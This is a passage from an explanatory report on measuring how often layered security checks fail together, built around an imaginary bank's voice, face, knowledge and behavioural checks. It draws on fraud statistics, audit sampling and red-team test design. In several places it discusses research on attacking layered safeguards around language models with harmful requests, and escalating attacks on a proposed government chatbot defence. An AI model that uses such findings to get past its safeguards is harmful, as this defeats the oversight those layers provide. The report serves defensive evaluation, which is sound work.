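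The measure describes how much the checks' failures overlap and gives little information about their accuracy. Among equipped impostors, the bank's checks fail independently and so count as four full layers, but they still let 66% of that group through. Reports of the number of layers should also include the joint miss rate.

A small test may include no attack that beats every check. The observed joint miss rate is then zero, which has no logarithm, so the test can give only a lower limit on the number of layers. Suppose none of 100 impostors beats all four of the bank's checks. The true joint miss rate could still be about 3%, so the bank could claim no more than about 2.3 layers with any confidence.

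### Beta factors and copulas

Nuclear engineers use a simpler summary, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause affecting the other components as well. If a pump fails 1% of the time when a plant needs it and β is 10%, common causes account for 0.1 percentage points and separate faults for the other 0.9. Two pumps then fail together about 0.1% + (0.9%)² = 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. In the basic model a common cause disables every pump, so adding a third would leave the rate of joint failure at about 0.1%.

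The beta factor works best for similar components, such as identical pumps, but the bank's checks differ, with miss rates from 10% to 40%. The basic model also assumes that a common cause defeats every check. That would fit a criminal who has taken over the customer's phone and can feed false signals to every check, but it fits the equipped impostors less well, because each check still stops one in ten of them.

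A latent-variable model replaces the two groups of impostors with a continuous scale. Each attack has a hidden quality, and the better the attack, the more likely every check is to miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed fit such a model to safeguards around language models. In their model, each safeguard has a general weakness and each harmful request has a difficulty, and given both, the safeguards fail independently. If the observed φ is higher than the φ the model predicts, the excess is correlation that the difficulty of the requests doesn't explain.

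A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. In the common Gaussian copula, every attack gets a score on each check, the scores follow a bell curve, and a check misses any attack that scores above its threshold. The thresholds are chosen to match each check's miss rate, and the correlation between the scores determines how often the checks miss the same attack.

Suppose every pair of the bank's checks has the same correlation between scores. With a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula gives a joint miss rate of about 3.2% for all four checks. Matching the 8.2% for voice and face requires a correlation of about 0.82, which raises the joint miss rate for all four to about 7.5%. A correlation of 0.82 between scores corresponds to a φ of 0.52 here, so using either number in place of the other gives the wrong answer.

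The copula and the mixture give the same joint miss rate for the voice and face checks, but 7.5% and 6.6% respectively for all four checks. Results for that one pair therefore can't show which model is more accurate. Even results for all six pairs wouldn't fully determine the joint miss rate for all four, because four checks can produce 16 patterns of stops and misses. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient, which some models of redundant software rely on, could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from input to input.

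The table compares what the methods need.

| Method | Data it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| φ or conditional miss rate | Results from two checks on the same attacks | Doesn't determine the joint miss rate of three or more checks |
| Mixture | The share of each kind of attacker, and each check's miss rate against each kind | Ignores differences within a group |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | Each check's miss rate and the joint miss rate of all of them | Doesn't measure accuracy |
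| Beta factor | Counts of all failures and of those with a common cause | Assumes similar components and a cause that defeats them all |
| Copula or other latent-variable model | Results from every check on many of the same attacks | The answer depends partly on the shape the analyst chooses |

A bank with results from all four checks on the same attacks should start by counting how many got past all four. It needs a statistical model mainly when that count is too small to trust, or when it wants to predict what would happen if the mix of attackers changed.

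### Formulas with an assumed correlation

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and, without such data, picks a correlation that sounds reasonable. One calculation concerns attackers who start with harmless questions and gradually escalate. They face four of the layers, including human review, and Patil estimates from the literature that these layers miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of such attacks. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.045%.

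Patil recognises that three of the layers rely on understanding the meaning of the text and might fail together. The paper therefore adds a correlation factor, ρ (rho), which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation:

joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

The paper's table gives joint miss rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for ρ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Patil calls the 0.7 case pessimistic and concludes that even then the layers are far better than a single defence.

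A joint miss rate of 8.2% is impossible with these layers. Human review misses only 5% of the attacks, so at most 5% can get past all four, however strongly the failures are correlated. The formula doesn't give 8.2% either. At ρ = 0.7, it gives 4.3% if the "worst layer" means the one that misses 30%, and 1.2% if it means the one that misses 5%. Under the first reading, it also gives 30% at complete correlation, six times the highest possible rate.

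Patil says that ρ is an estimate and that someone needs to measure how the layers' failures are correlated. Correcting the arithmetic wouldn't solve the main problem, because nothing in the calculation shows whether a ρ of 0.3 or 0.7 is closer to the truth. In the paper's table, that choice changes the answer tenfold. Lohn's dependence factor is also an assumption, but it is useful for showing how quickly the benefit of extra layers can disappear.

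## Estimating correlation from fraud records

To measure how often its four checks miss the same attacks, the imaginary bank needs to know how each check performed against every attack. An ideal record would have a row for every attempt to get into an account, including blocked ones. Each row would show whether the person was the real customer and give the results of all four checks, even those that normally wouldn't run after a refusal.

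The bank could use such a record to sort impostors' attempts into four groups for any pair of checks. The table shows these groups for voice and face, using 10,000 attacks and the earlier mixture in which 10% of impostors are equipped.

| | Face check missed | Face check stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice check missed | 822 | 1,178 | 2,000 |
| Voice check stopped | 178 | 7,822 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

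These counts give a φ of 0.52. Public fraud statistics don't include any of these counts, and a bank that ends an attempt as soon as it fails one check can fill in only the top row and the second row's total.

### What fraud totals leave out

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

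Customers are unlikely to complain about an attempt that their bank quietly blocks, so complaint totals don't show how many attempts failed. Suppose the imaginary bank's customers report 66 successful frauds. Those reports could result from 1,000 attempts against checks with a joint miss rate of 6.6%, or from 33,000 attempts against checks that fail independently and have a joint miss rate of 0.2%.

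The FBI's totals also don't show which checks a criminal faced. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, but their victims typically send the money themselves, so a bank's identity checks correctly recognise the customer. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, is closer to the Fideuram and Arup frauds, but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it mentioned AI.

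The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI, which usually depends on what the victim noticed. Investment scam losses with this label came to $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI argues that the gap shows many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure could be lower, though, because the label seems to cover complaints from victims who invested in a fake AI company, even if the criminals didn't use AI.

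The bigger problem for estimating correlation is that victims are least likely to notice the best fakes. Those fakes are also the most likely to beat several checks, so a sample of AI-related complaints probably contains too few of them.

Britain's figures include some data on blocked fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, separates unauthorised payments, which a criminal makes without the customer's permission, from payments that a criminal tricks the customer into making. The imaginary bank's checks are mainly meant to stop unauthorised payments. In 2025, criminals took £104.4 million in unauthorised payments through online, telephone and mobile banking, and banks prevented another £240.2 million.

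About 30p of every pound that criminals tried to steal therefore got through. This is the closest figure in these public sources to a joint miss rate, but it measures the share of money stolen rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. The number of successful attacks and the amount stolen can move in opposite directions. In 2025, successful remote banking frauds rose 11%, to 37,646, while the losses fell 27%. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money, so it doesn't report the number of failed attempts. It also doesn't break down the prevented total by which check stopped the fraud.

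US banks describe individual cases in suspicious activity reports, which they file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The reports contain written accounts of what happened and can cover attempted transactions, so in principle they could show which checks a criminal got past.

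FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* examined reports from 2021 and found about 1.6 million involving identity, covering $212 billion in suspicious activity. It sorted the cases by whether the criminal had got around validation of identity information, verification that it belonged to the person, or authentication of a returning customer. Some reports involved more than one of these, but the analysis kept only the main one. A case in which a criminal used a forged document and then a stolen password would therefore appear under only one heading, and the published analysis loses this direct evidence of joint failure.

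Data on deepfakes is thinner. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) described an increase since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes but gave no number. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* noted at the time that no data existed to quantify the cost to US banks. FinCEN asked banks to add a key term to relevant reports, which should make them easier to count. Its list of publications for fiscal 2025 includes trend analyses of fentanyl and Chinese money laundering, but none of deepfakes.

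A later count might not help much with estimating correlation. The headline results of FinCEN's 2026 analysis of cryptocurrency investment scams were nearly 34,000 reports and $12.7 billion in suspected scams, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so they mostly contain attacks that worked.

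NIST recommends that identity services track how often people fail each step of identity proofing, along with rates of confirmed, suspected and reported fraud. But a service could report all these rates without recording which combination of checks any impostor got past.

### Following 10,000 attacks through the bank

A bank's own logs are more useful because they can include attempts that failed. The table shows 10,000 attacks going through the four checks in order, first under independence and then under the mixture.

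| Check | Miss rate against all attacks | Attacks left if the checks are independent | Attacks left in the mixture | Miss rate among attacks that reach the check in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Face | 10% | 200 | 822 | 41% |
| Knowledge questions | 40% | 80 | 733 | 89% |
| Behavioural monitoring | 25% | 20 | 657 | 90% |

In the mixture, the face check misses 41% of the attacks that reach it but only 10% of all attacks, which suggests a common cause. The miss rate also rises at each later check, but the bank shouldn't rely on that comparison alone. Because the questions are weaker than the face check, the miss rate would rise from 10% at the face check to 40% at the questions even if the checks were independent.

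The bank might also see this pattern if it had tested its later checks against unrealistically easy attacks. The voice check is a partial control because every attacker encounters it. If it misses 20% of real attacks, as it did in testing, the criminals' fake voices are probably about as good as the testers'. Their fake faces and stolen answers could still be better than the testers'.

The count of 657 in 10,000 is reliable only if the bank knows about every attack, and in practice some are missing from its records.

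The most incomplete records are files that a bank opens only when a customer loses money. Every fraud in those files got past every check, so each check appears to have a miss rate of 100%. The correlation φ can't be calculated from these files because each check's result is the same for every attack. Logging refused attempts too solves this problem but creates others.

### Running later checks on blocked attempts

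In the example, the voice check stops 8,000 attacks. If the bank ends those calls immediately, it never learns how the face check would have done against them. Its records would then fit either a strong negative correlation or a strong positive one. φ for the two checks could be anything from −0.73, if the face check would have missed all 8,000, to 0.60, if it would have stopped them all.

The remedy is silent scoring, in which the bank picks some blocked attempts at random, runs the remaining checks on them and records the results, but still refuses the attempts whatever the results. Suppose it does this for 800 of the 8,000 attempts, and the face check misses 18. The bank can then estimate that the face check would have missed about 180 of the 8,000, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 280. That narrows φ to between about 0.48 and 0.55.

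The bank could see that the two checks' failures overlapped even before it calculated φ. The face check missed 41% of the impostors who had beaten the voice check, but only about 2% of those who hadn't.

Silent scoring is easiest when the later check needs nothing more from the caller. To test the face check, the bank would have to ask for a video after the voice check had failed, and hold any payment until the end. Some impostors would hang up, and those who stayed might be better prepared than average, so the bank should record who left and not count them as stopped by the face check. Real customers wrongly refused by the voice check would also face a longer process, but testing only a small random sample of failed calls would limit that burden.

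### Fraud that nobody has discovered

The 657 attacks that beat all four checks are the hardest to count, because the bank accepted them as genuine. It usually finds out when a customer complains, which may take months. If the criminal invented the identity, perhaps using some real details, there may be no customer to complain. FinCEN reports that institutions often detect AI-generated content in identity documents only when they recheck the account-opening papers.

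Missing the attacks that beat every check makes the checks look less correlated than they are. Suppose the bank scores every attempt on all four checks, but only identifies an attacker when at least one check stops the attack. It would record 9,343 attacks, none of which beat all four checks. The correlation (φ) between voice and face check failures would appear to be 0.19 instead of 0.52. The face check would seem to miss 12% of the impostors who beat the voice check, when it misses 41%.

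Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and describes a closely related problem in medicine called verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who seem ill, they can misjudge how accurate the original diagnosis was.

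Random audits are a partial remedy. The bank picks accepted sessions at random, contacts the customers through details already on file and asks whether they made the payments. If it audits 1 session in 100, it counts each fraud it finds as 100 frauds.

Fraud is rare, so a simple random audit has to be large to find many cases. Suppose the 657 successful attacks are among a million accepted sessions. An audit of 10,000 sessions would find about seven of them, which is consistent with anything from about 300 to 1,400 frauds in total. Auditing suspicious sessions at a higher rate would help. If 500 of the frauds were among the 50,000 most suspicious sessions, the bank could audit one in ten of those and find about 50 frauds with only 5,000 audits. It would still need to audit some of the other 950,000 sessions to learn about the fakes that look most normal.

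Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied a similar choice in insurance. An insurer typically investigates the claims that its model rates as most suspicious, and learns for certain only about those claims. Their simulations suggest that an insurer who always does this may never learn the true pattern of fraud. Choosing claims at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be chosen, worked better. For the bank, this means giving every session some chance of an audit and recording that chance.

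Even good audits describe only the past, and Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a bank can't establish the current risk from its records alone. The records would be the same whether none or all of the recent payments with unknown outcomes were fraudulent. The bank therefore has to assume some limit on how quickly fraud is changing, which is a strong assumption when attackers can switch to a new voice generator at any time.

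Deng also measured the workload in simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets. If fraud patterns stayed the same, the method could automate 67% to 84% of decisions. Staff still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, including audits. Too little auditing delayed automation, but beyond some point extra audits created more work than they saved.

### Estimating hidden fraud from two lists

Another way to count undiscovered fraud is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half the population.

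The bank could use two lists of confirmed frauds, one from customers' complaints and one from investigations of accounts that received stolen money. The simplest estimate of the total multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of frauds on both. Chapman's version works better with small numbers:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of frauds on both. Suppose customers report 400 of the 657 frauds, investigators find 200, and 122 are on both lists. The formula gives 654, three below the true total. The bank knows about 478 frauds, so it would estimate that another 176 remain undiscovered.

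The method assumes the two lists are independent, the same assumption that caused trouble with the checks. If customers and investigators both tend to notice large thefts, more frauds will appear on both lists. With 160 frauds on both lists, the estimate falls to 500, and the bank would think it had missed only 60 frauds when it had missed 217. If investigators instead skip cases that customers have already reported, the overlap shrinks. With 60 on both, the estimate rises to 1,320, about twice the true number.

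Too little overlap also distorted an estimate in an experiment described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Researchers searched for links between mathematical results by label and by name. An author normally cites a result one way or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up by name, which inflated the estimated total.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) warns that capture–recapture always needs some assumption that the data can't test, and that the classical estimates come out too low when some cases are harder to catch than others. Accounts under invented identities, for example, are harder to catch because no customer will report them. One approach in the paper is to set a limit on how strongly the lists could depend on each other and calculate a range of totals. For the bank, a range would reflect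 the uncertainty better than a single number.

### When the checks decide what counts as fraud

Banks also have to decide which blocked attempts were really attacks. The easiest method is to count every refusal as a caught impostor, but that uses the check's own decisions to measure its accuracy. If a voice check stops 8,000 impostors, lets 2,000 through, and wrongly refuses 10,000 real customers, the bank will record 18,000 blocked attacks out of 20,000. The check's miss rate will appear to be 10%, when it actually missed 2,000 of 10,000 impostors, or 20%.

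Error rates estimated by comparing several checks with one another can depend on which checks are included. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) used malware detectors' own verdicts to estimate their error rates. With 47 detectors, it estimated that one well-known product wrongly flagged 18.7% of harmless files. With only four popular detectors, the estimate for the same product was 5.8%. The paper treats 18.7% as the true rate and recommends using as many detectors as possible.

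The imaginary bank has only four checks, and adding more would help less if the new ones made the same mistakes. It needs evidence from outside these checks, such as a call to the customer on a known number, a police investigation or confirmation from the bank that received the money. When it has no such evidence, it should record the attempt as unknown, because treating it as genuine could hide the frauds that matter most.

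### Repeat attempts and different kinds of attacker

The 10,000 attacks in a fraud log may come from far fewer than 10,000 attackers. One group might try the same cloned voice on 50 accounts, and its attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. If a bank treats those attempts as independent evidence, it will be too confident in its correlation estimate.

A standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

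1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of attempts per group, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same group. Suppose 200 groups each make 50 attempts and r is 0.2. The correction is 10.8, so the 10,000 attempts give about as much information as 930 unrelated ones. The margin of error on the 6.6% joint miss rate grows from about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

To apply the correction, the bank has to work out which attempts are linked. Shared devices, receiving accounts or borrowed faces are useful clues, and FinCEN lists coordinated activity among similar accounts as a possible warning sign. Published totals rarely allow such grouping. UK Finance, for example, counts the cards or accounts that criminals defraud, so one criminal who defrauds 50 accounts produces 50 cases.

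The bank also needs to choose whether to count attempts or attackers. An impostor who fails twice and then succeeds has beaten the checks in only one of three attempts, but the bank has still lost the money. Miss rates per attempt are right for comparing checks, while miss rates per attacker are more useful for predicting losses, provided that the bank correctly links each attacker's attempts.

When ordinary criminals and equipped impostors are combined, φ and the joint miss rate both depend on how common each kind of attacker is. If equipped impostors rose from 10% to 20% of the total and every check performed as before against each group, φ would rise to 0.63 and the joint miss rate would double to 13.1%. Last year's figures would then be a poor guide to both.

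The bank should therefore estimate miss rates separately for each kind of attacker. It shouldn't rely on its current deepfake detector to sort them, because every fake the detector missed would go into the ordinary group. Investigators could examine stored recordings later with newer tools, or use evidence seized from the criminals. The bank should also report how many attackers they can't classify.

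### What to keep and what to share

A bank could make most of these corrections if it kept the following information for each attempt.

| What to record | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Coded identifiers for the attempt, the account and any suspected group | To link repeat attempts |
| Date and route, such as normal login or account recovery | To separate checks in series from alternative routes |
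| Each check's score, decision, threshold and software version | To measure overlap and see what a different threshold would have done |
| Whether each check ran normally, ran silently or didn't run, and the chance of selection | To correct for blocked attempts and random sampling |
| The final decision and any loss | To separate blocked attempts from successful ones |
| Customer, impostor or unknown, with the date and source of the finding | To avoid treating a check's own decision as the truth |
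| Kind of attack and the evidence for it | To separate equipped impostors from others |
| Whether the bank audited the attempt, and the chance of selection | To estimate undiscovered fraud |

One bank may still see too few joint failures to learn much. If it records five in a year, its long-run annual average could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve. Ten similar banks that record 50 between them could narrow their combined average to between about 37 and 66.

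For each kind of attacker, each bank could share 16 counts, one for every pattern of stops and misses, without exchanging customers' names or recordings. It would also need to share how many groups were behind the attacks. The banks would need to share which products and thresholds they used too, because otherwise the combined figures would mix strong checks with weak ones.

Capture–recapture needs even less, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. It uses only three totals: the cases that only one source found, those that only the other found, and those that both found. But someone still has to match individual cases to count those that both sources found. Banks would also have to match attackers so that a group that targeted several banks is counted only once. A trusted organisation could do the matching with coded identifiers and return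 only totals.

Banks already share a lot of information about fraud. UK Finance says its members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025. RegTech Analyst's *Fraud rises 6% as identity crime dominates UK cases* reports that members of Cifas, a British fraud prevention organisation, filed more than 444,000 cases to a shared database that year. In the United States, section 314(b) lets registered institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN says more than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned using it.

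These exchanges mainly help institutions recognise suspicious people, accounts and stolen data. Banks would probably need a separate agreement to share counts of which checks failed together. NIST requires organisations to set up ways for their security and fraud teams to exchange information, and recommends doing the same with outside partners, though it warns that regulations may complicate this. Banks also have a good reason not to publish detailed results, because a table showing which checks most often failed together would help criminals decide which bank to attack.

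## Estimating correlation by red-team testing

Fraud records leave out undiscovered attacks, and they rarely show whether later checks would have caught an attempt that an earlier one blocked. A red-team test, an authorised attack that measures how well safeguards hold, avoids both problems. The testers know that every attempt is an attack, and the bank can run all four checks on each one.

The imaginary bank can't learn from separate tests how often its checks fail together, no matter how many attacks the tests include. It has to test the checks against the same attacks, and it first has to decide what "the same" means.

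### Same customer, same attempt or whole system

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. Their definitions are for the safeguards around language models but also work for the bank.

Shared vulnerability is the extent to which the same customers are easy to impersonate at two checks when testers attack each check separately. To measure this, testers prepare the best voice attack they can for each test customer and, in another session, the best face attack. They then compare the list of customers for whom they beat the voice check with the list for the face check.

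Same-attempt failure is how often two checks miss the same attempt. To measure it, the testers make one attempt with both a voice and a face, and both checks judge it. The formula for the joint miss rate uses this quantity.

Whole-system success is how often the testers reach the money when the bank's checks run in their usual order and can block them.

| Quantity | What stays the same | What the bank can use it for |
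|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The customer, while the attack changes for each check | Finding customers who need extra protection |
| Same-attempt failure | The attempt, which every check judges | Calculating φ and finding checks that overlap |
| Whole-system success | The system, which the testers may attack as they like | Setting transfer limits and fraud reserves |

Shared vulnerability can be high even when same-attempt failure is zero. Suppose the testers beat the voice check for 30 of 100 customers and the face check for the same 30, so φ across customers is 1. They beat the voice check with speech generated in advance, but in a video session they have to speak live. If the voice check catches all their live clones, no attempt beats both checks.

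The reverse can also happen. With enough time to prepare, the testers might beat each check for 90 customers and both checks for 81, the number expected under independence, so φ across customers is zero. But if they make half their attempts with new software that usually beats both checks and half with old software that usually beats neither, φ across attempts will be high.

Neither figure predicts how often an attacker would beat the whole system. In a real session, the attacker has to keep up the voice, the face and the answers at the same time, which may be harder than beating each check alone. But the attacker can also try again after a refusal, switch to account recovery or persuade an employee to overlook a failed check. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the full set of safeguards let through more attacks than the separate results predicted, wherever the data could show a difference.

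Even careful researchers can confuse these quantities. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described safeguards that "fail on the same inputs", although each safeguard had been tested on different inputs.

### Designing a sound test

The bank needs at least two phases of testing. In the scoring phase, every check judges every attempt and records its result without ending the session. The records show which of the 16 possible patterns of stops and misses each attempt produced, so the bank can measure how often checks fail on the same attempt. In the live phase, the checks block attempts as usual, and the testers try to reach the money by any route the bank permits, including account recovery. This phase measures how often the system as a whole stops them.

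The testers should imitate volunteers who have agreed to let the bank copy their voices and faces. Invented customers wouldn't work, because they would have no childhood posts to find online and no past sessions for behavioural monitoring to use as a comparison. The volunteers should use their test accounts normally for several weeks beforehand. The group should include people who post a lot online and people who post almost nothing, because customers' public exposure is one of the things that can make the checks fail together.

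The material testers receive matters as much as whom they imitate. If the bank gives them 20 minutes of speech from each volunteer, as Hong and colleagues had, it will learn how well it would withstand a well-prepared attacker. To learn about a more typical attacker, it should have some testers find their own material.

The bank should therefore include attackers at several skill levels and report their results separately. Some could use their own voices and faces, some consumer software, and some could have specialist help and plenty of time.

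The strongest testers must beat each check at least occasionally, because the bank can't calculate φ if, for example, the face check stops every attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with their strongest safeguard, and chose a weakly protected language model as their main target. They suggest two inexpensive trial runs without safeguards, to confirm that some attacks succeed and some legitimate requests get through. The volunteers should also complete genuine sessions with the checks running, since a bank could stop every impostor by refusing everyone.

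Testing with the safeguards switched off also measures how often attacks fail for other reasons. At the bank, the face-swapping software might crash, or the tester might not find the transfer page. If the bank doesn't know how often this happens, it may credit its checks with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

The testers should repeat the whole test with new fakes, because a single result may be due to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against an unprotected model and measured how closely the runs agreed. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so separate runs tend to succeed on the same ones. If two safeguards appear to share no more vulnerabilities than two runs without safeguards do, there is no reason to attribute the overlap to the safeguards. On one of the models Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, a third run overturned a result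 that had seemed clear after two.

Finally, the bank has to decide in advance how to count attempts that a check refers to a member of staff, because a manager who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick the miss rate they prefer. Suppose that in 2,000 attempts, 4 beat all four checks, and another 16 beat three checks before behavioural monitoring refers them to a reviewer. The joint miss rate is 0.2% if the bank counts referrals as stops and 1% if it counts them as misses.

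A reasonable rule is to count a referral as a miss only if the reviewer approves it. The reviewers should work at their normal pace and shouldn't know which sessions are part of the test. If a reviewer reaches no decision, the bank should record that separately and report the joint miss rate with and without counting such cases as misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed faced a similar problem when the AI model judging their results sometimes refused to give a verdict. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points, so they sent them to a second model. They also fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before the first run and disclosed two later departures from the plan.

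### How many attempts the bank needs

The bank would like to show that its joint miss rate is no higher than 0.2%, the figure it got by multiplying. Suppose the testers make n independent attempts and none beats all four checks. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

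The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Engineers call this the rule of three. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, applies it to false acceptances in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021). For a limit of 0.2%, n has to be about 1,500.

Even a good system could fail this test. If the true rate of joint misses were 0.1%, half of what the bank claims, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 attempts would be only 22%. One joint miss raises the number of attempts needed to about 2,400, and two raise it to about 3,150. The bank should choose the number of attempts beforehand, because testers who continue until the result looks good will sometimes get a good result by chance.

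Showing that the 0.2% claim is wrong takes far fewer attempts, so a bank with a small budget should start by trying to do that. If the earlier mixture is right and 10% of the testers' attempts come from equipped impostors, the joint miss rate is 6.6%. A test of 100 attempts would then produce two or more joint misses about 99% of the time, compared with less than 2% if the claim were true.

Overlap between two checks is also fairly easy to detect. In 500 attempts with the same mixture, about 100 would beat the voice check. The face check would miss about 41% of those (95% range about 32% to 51%), well above its overall miss rate of 10%.

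These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same team aren't. If a team's cloning software leaves a trace that the bank's detector recognises, the detector may stop every attempt the team makes, and the thousandth will add almost nothing to what the bank learned from the first few. The correction for repeat attempts in fraud records, 1 + (k − 1)r, roughly estimates how much information is lost. The table applies it to 1,500 attempts without a joint miss, assuming that the correlation r between two attempts by the same team is only 0.05.

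| Who makes the 1,500 attempts | Equivalent number of independent attempts | Approximate 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 unrelated attackers, one attempt each | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30 teams, 50 attempts each | 435 | 0.7% |
| 5 teams, 300 attempts each | 94 | 3.2% |
| One team | 20 | 15% |

One team's result is useless, because the bank already knows that the face check limits the joint miss rate to 10%. Keeping that team working wouldn't help either, because with r at 0.05, one team's attempts can never be worth more than 20 independent ones. To support a low figure, the bank has to hire more teams and make sure they use different software.

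In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, all 300 attempts to beat their full set of safeguards on one model failed. The two researchers appropriately reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget, rather than a miss rate of zero. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, but the attempts covered only 100 harmful requests, three times each, so the real limit is probably higher.

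### Fake faces and fingerprints

*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues and colleagues, 2009) and *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters* (Johnson, Tan and Schuckers, 2010) challenged the assumption, common at the time, that an impostor would have to fake every trait to beat a system that checked both a face and a fingerprint.

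These systems had this weakness because they merged the scores from their checks and applied one threshold to the total, rather than requiring a pass on each check. Suppose a system adds a face score and a fingerprint score and accepts anyone above 1.2. An impostor whose own face scores 0.35 can get in with a fake fingerprint that scores 0.9. A separate threshold of 0.6 for each check would stop this impostor at the face check. A bank that adds the scores from its four checks into one risk score could have the same weakness.

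Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, write that a combined system gives an intruder more places to attack. That matters most when beating only some of the checks is enough to get in. According to *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), combined systems are generally more robust than single ones, but not always.

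The early studies didn't make any fake fingerprints. They assumed that a fake would score exactly as well as the real thing and drew its scores from those of genuine users. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, replaced this worst case with a sliding scale that they call "fake strength", written α (alpha). In their simplest model, the average score of a fake is:

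average fake score = α × (average genuine score) + (1 − α) × (average impostor score)

At α = 0, the fake works no better than the impostor's own face or finger, and at α = 1 it works as well as a perfect copy. Scores from 517 people showed that one widely used way of combining scores could be highly vulnerable even to weak fakes of a single trait. The bank could use the same scale to describe its testers' skill.

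Later experiments with fake fingerprints and faces were more reassuring. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) drew on fingerprints made from materials such as gelatine, silicone and latex, and on faces copied with photographs, screens and masks. Most of these fakes scored between an ordinary impostor and a genuine user, so the worst-case assumption exaggerated the danger. The researchers therefore built a model in which the strength of the fake varies from one attack to the next, and they report that it reliably predicted how systems would perform against newer fakes.

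That reassurance may not apply to generative AI. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the voice clones had average scores close to or within the usual range for genuine recordings. The perfect-copy assumption, which was too pessimistic for gelatine fingers, may therefore be a reasonable approximation for a good voice clone.

This research shows that a single fake can sometimes beat a combined system, but it doesn't measure how often two fakes of the same person succeed together, so it doesn't give the bank a value of φ for two fakes. Akhtar and colleagues assumed that face and fingerprint scores were independent among genuine users and among impostors, and said that no public data set at the time contained fakes of several traits. Biggio and colleagues took their fake faces and fake fingerprints from separate collections.

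Recent deepfake research has the same gap. *Face Deepfakes* describes a test with 36 people, five ways of generating fakes and five face recognition models, but no voice check. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have targeted both a voice check and a face check in the same attempt, although the equipment for such a test is no longer unusual.

### Overlapping misses among security products

Computer security has better data, because a laboratory can send the same malicious file to dozens of products. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013), published by the testing company NSS Labs, covers 37 products from 24 vendors, including firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and antivirus software. The laboratory attacked them with exploits, which are pieces of code or data that take advantage of a flaw in software. For each of 606 pairs of products, Frei counted the exploits that both had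 missed.

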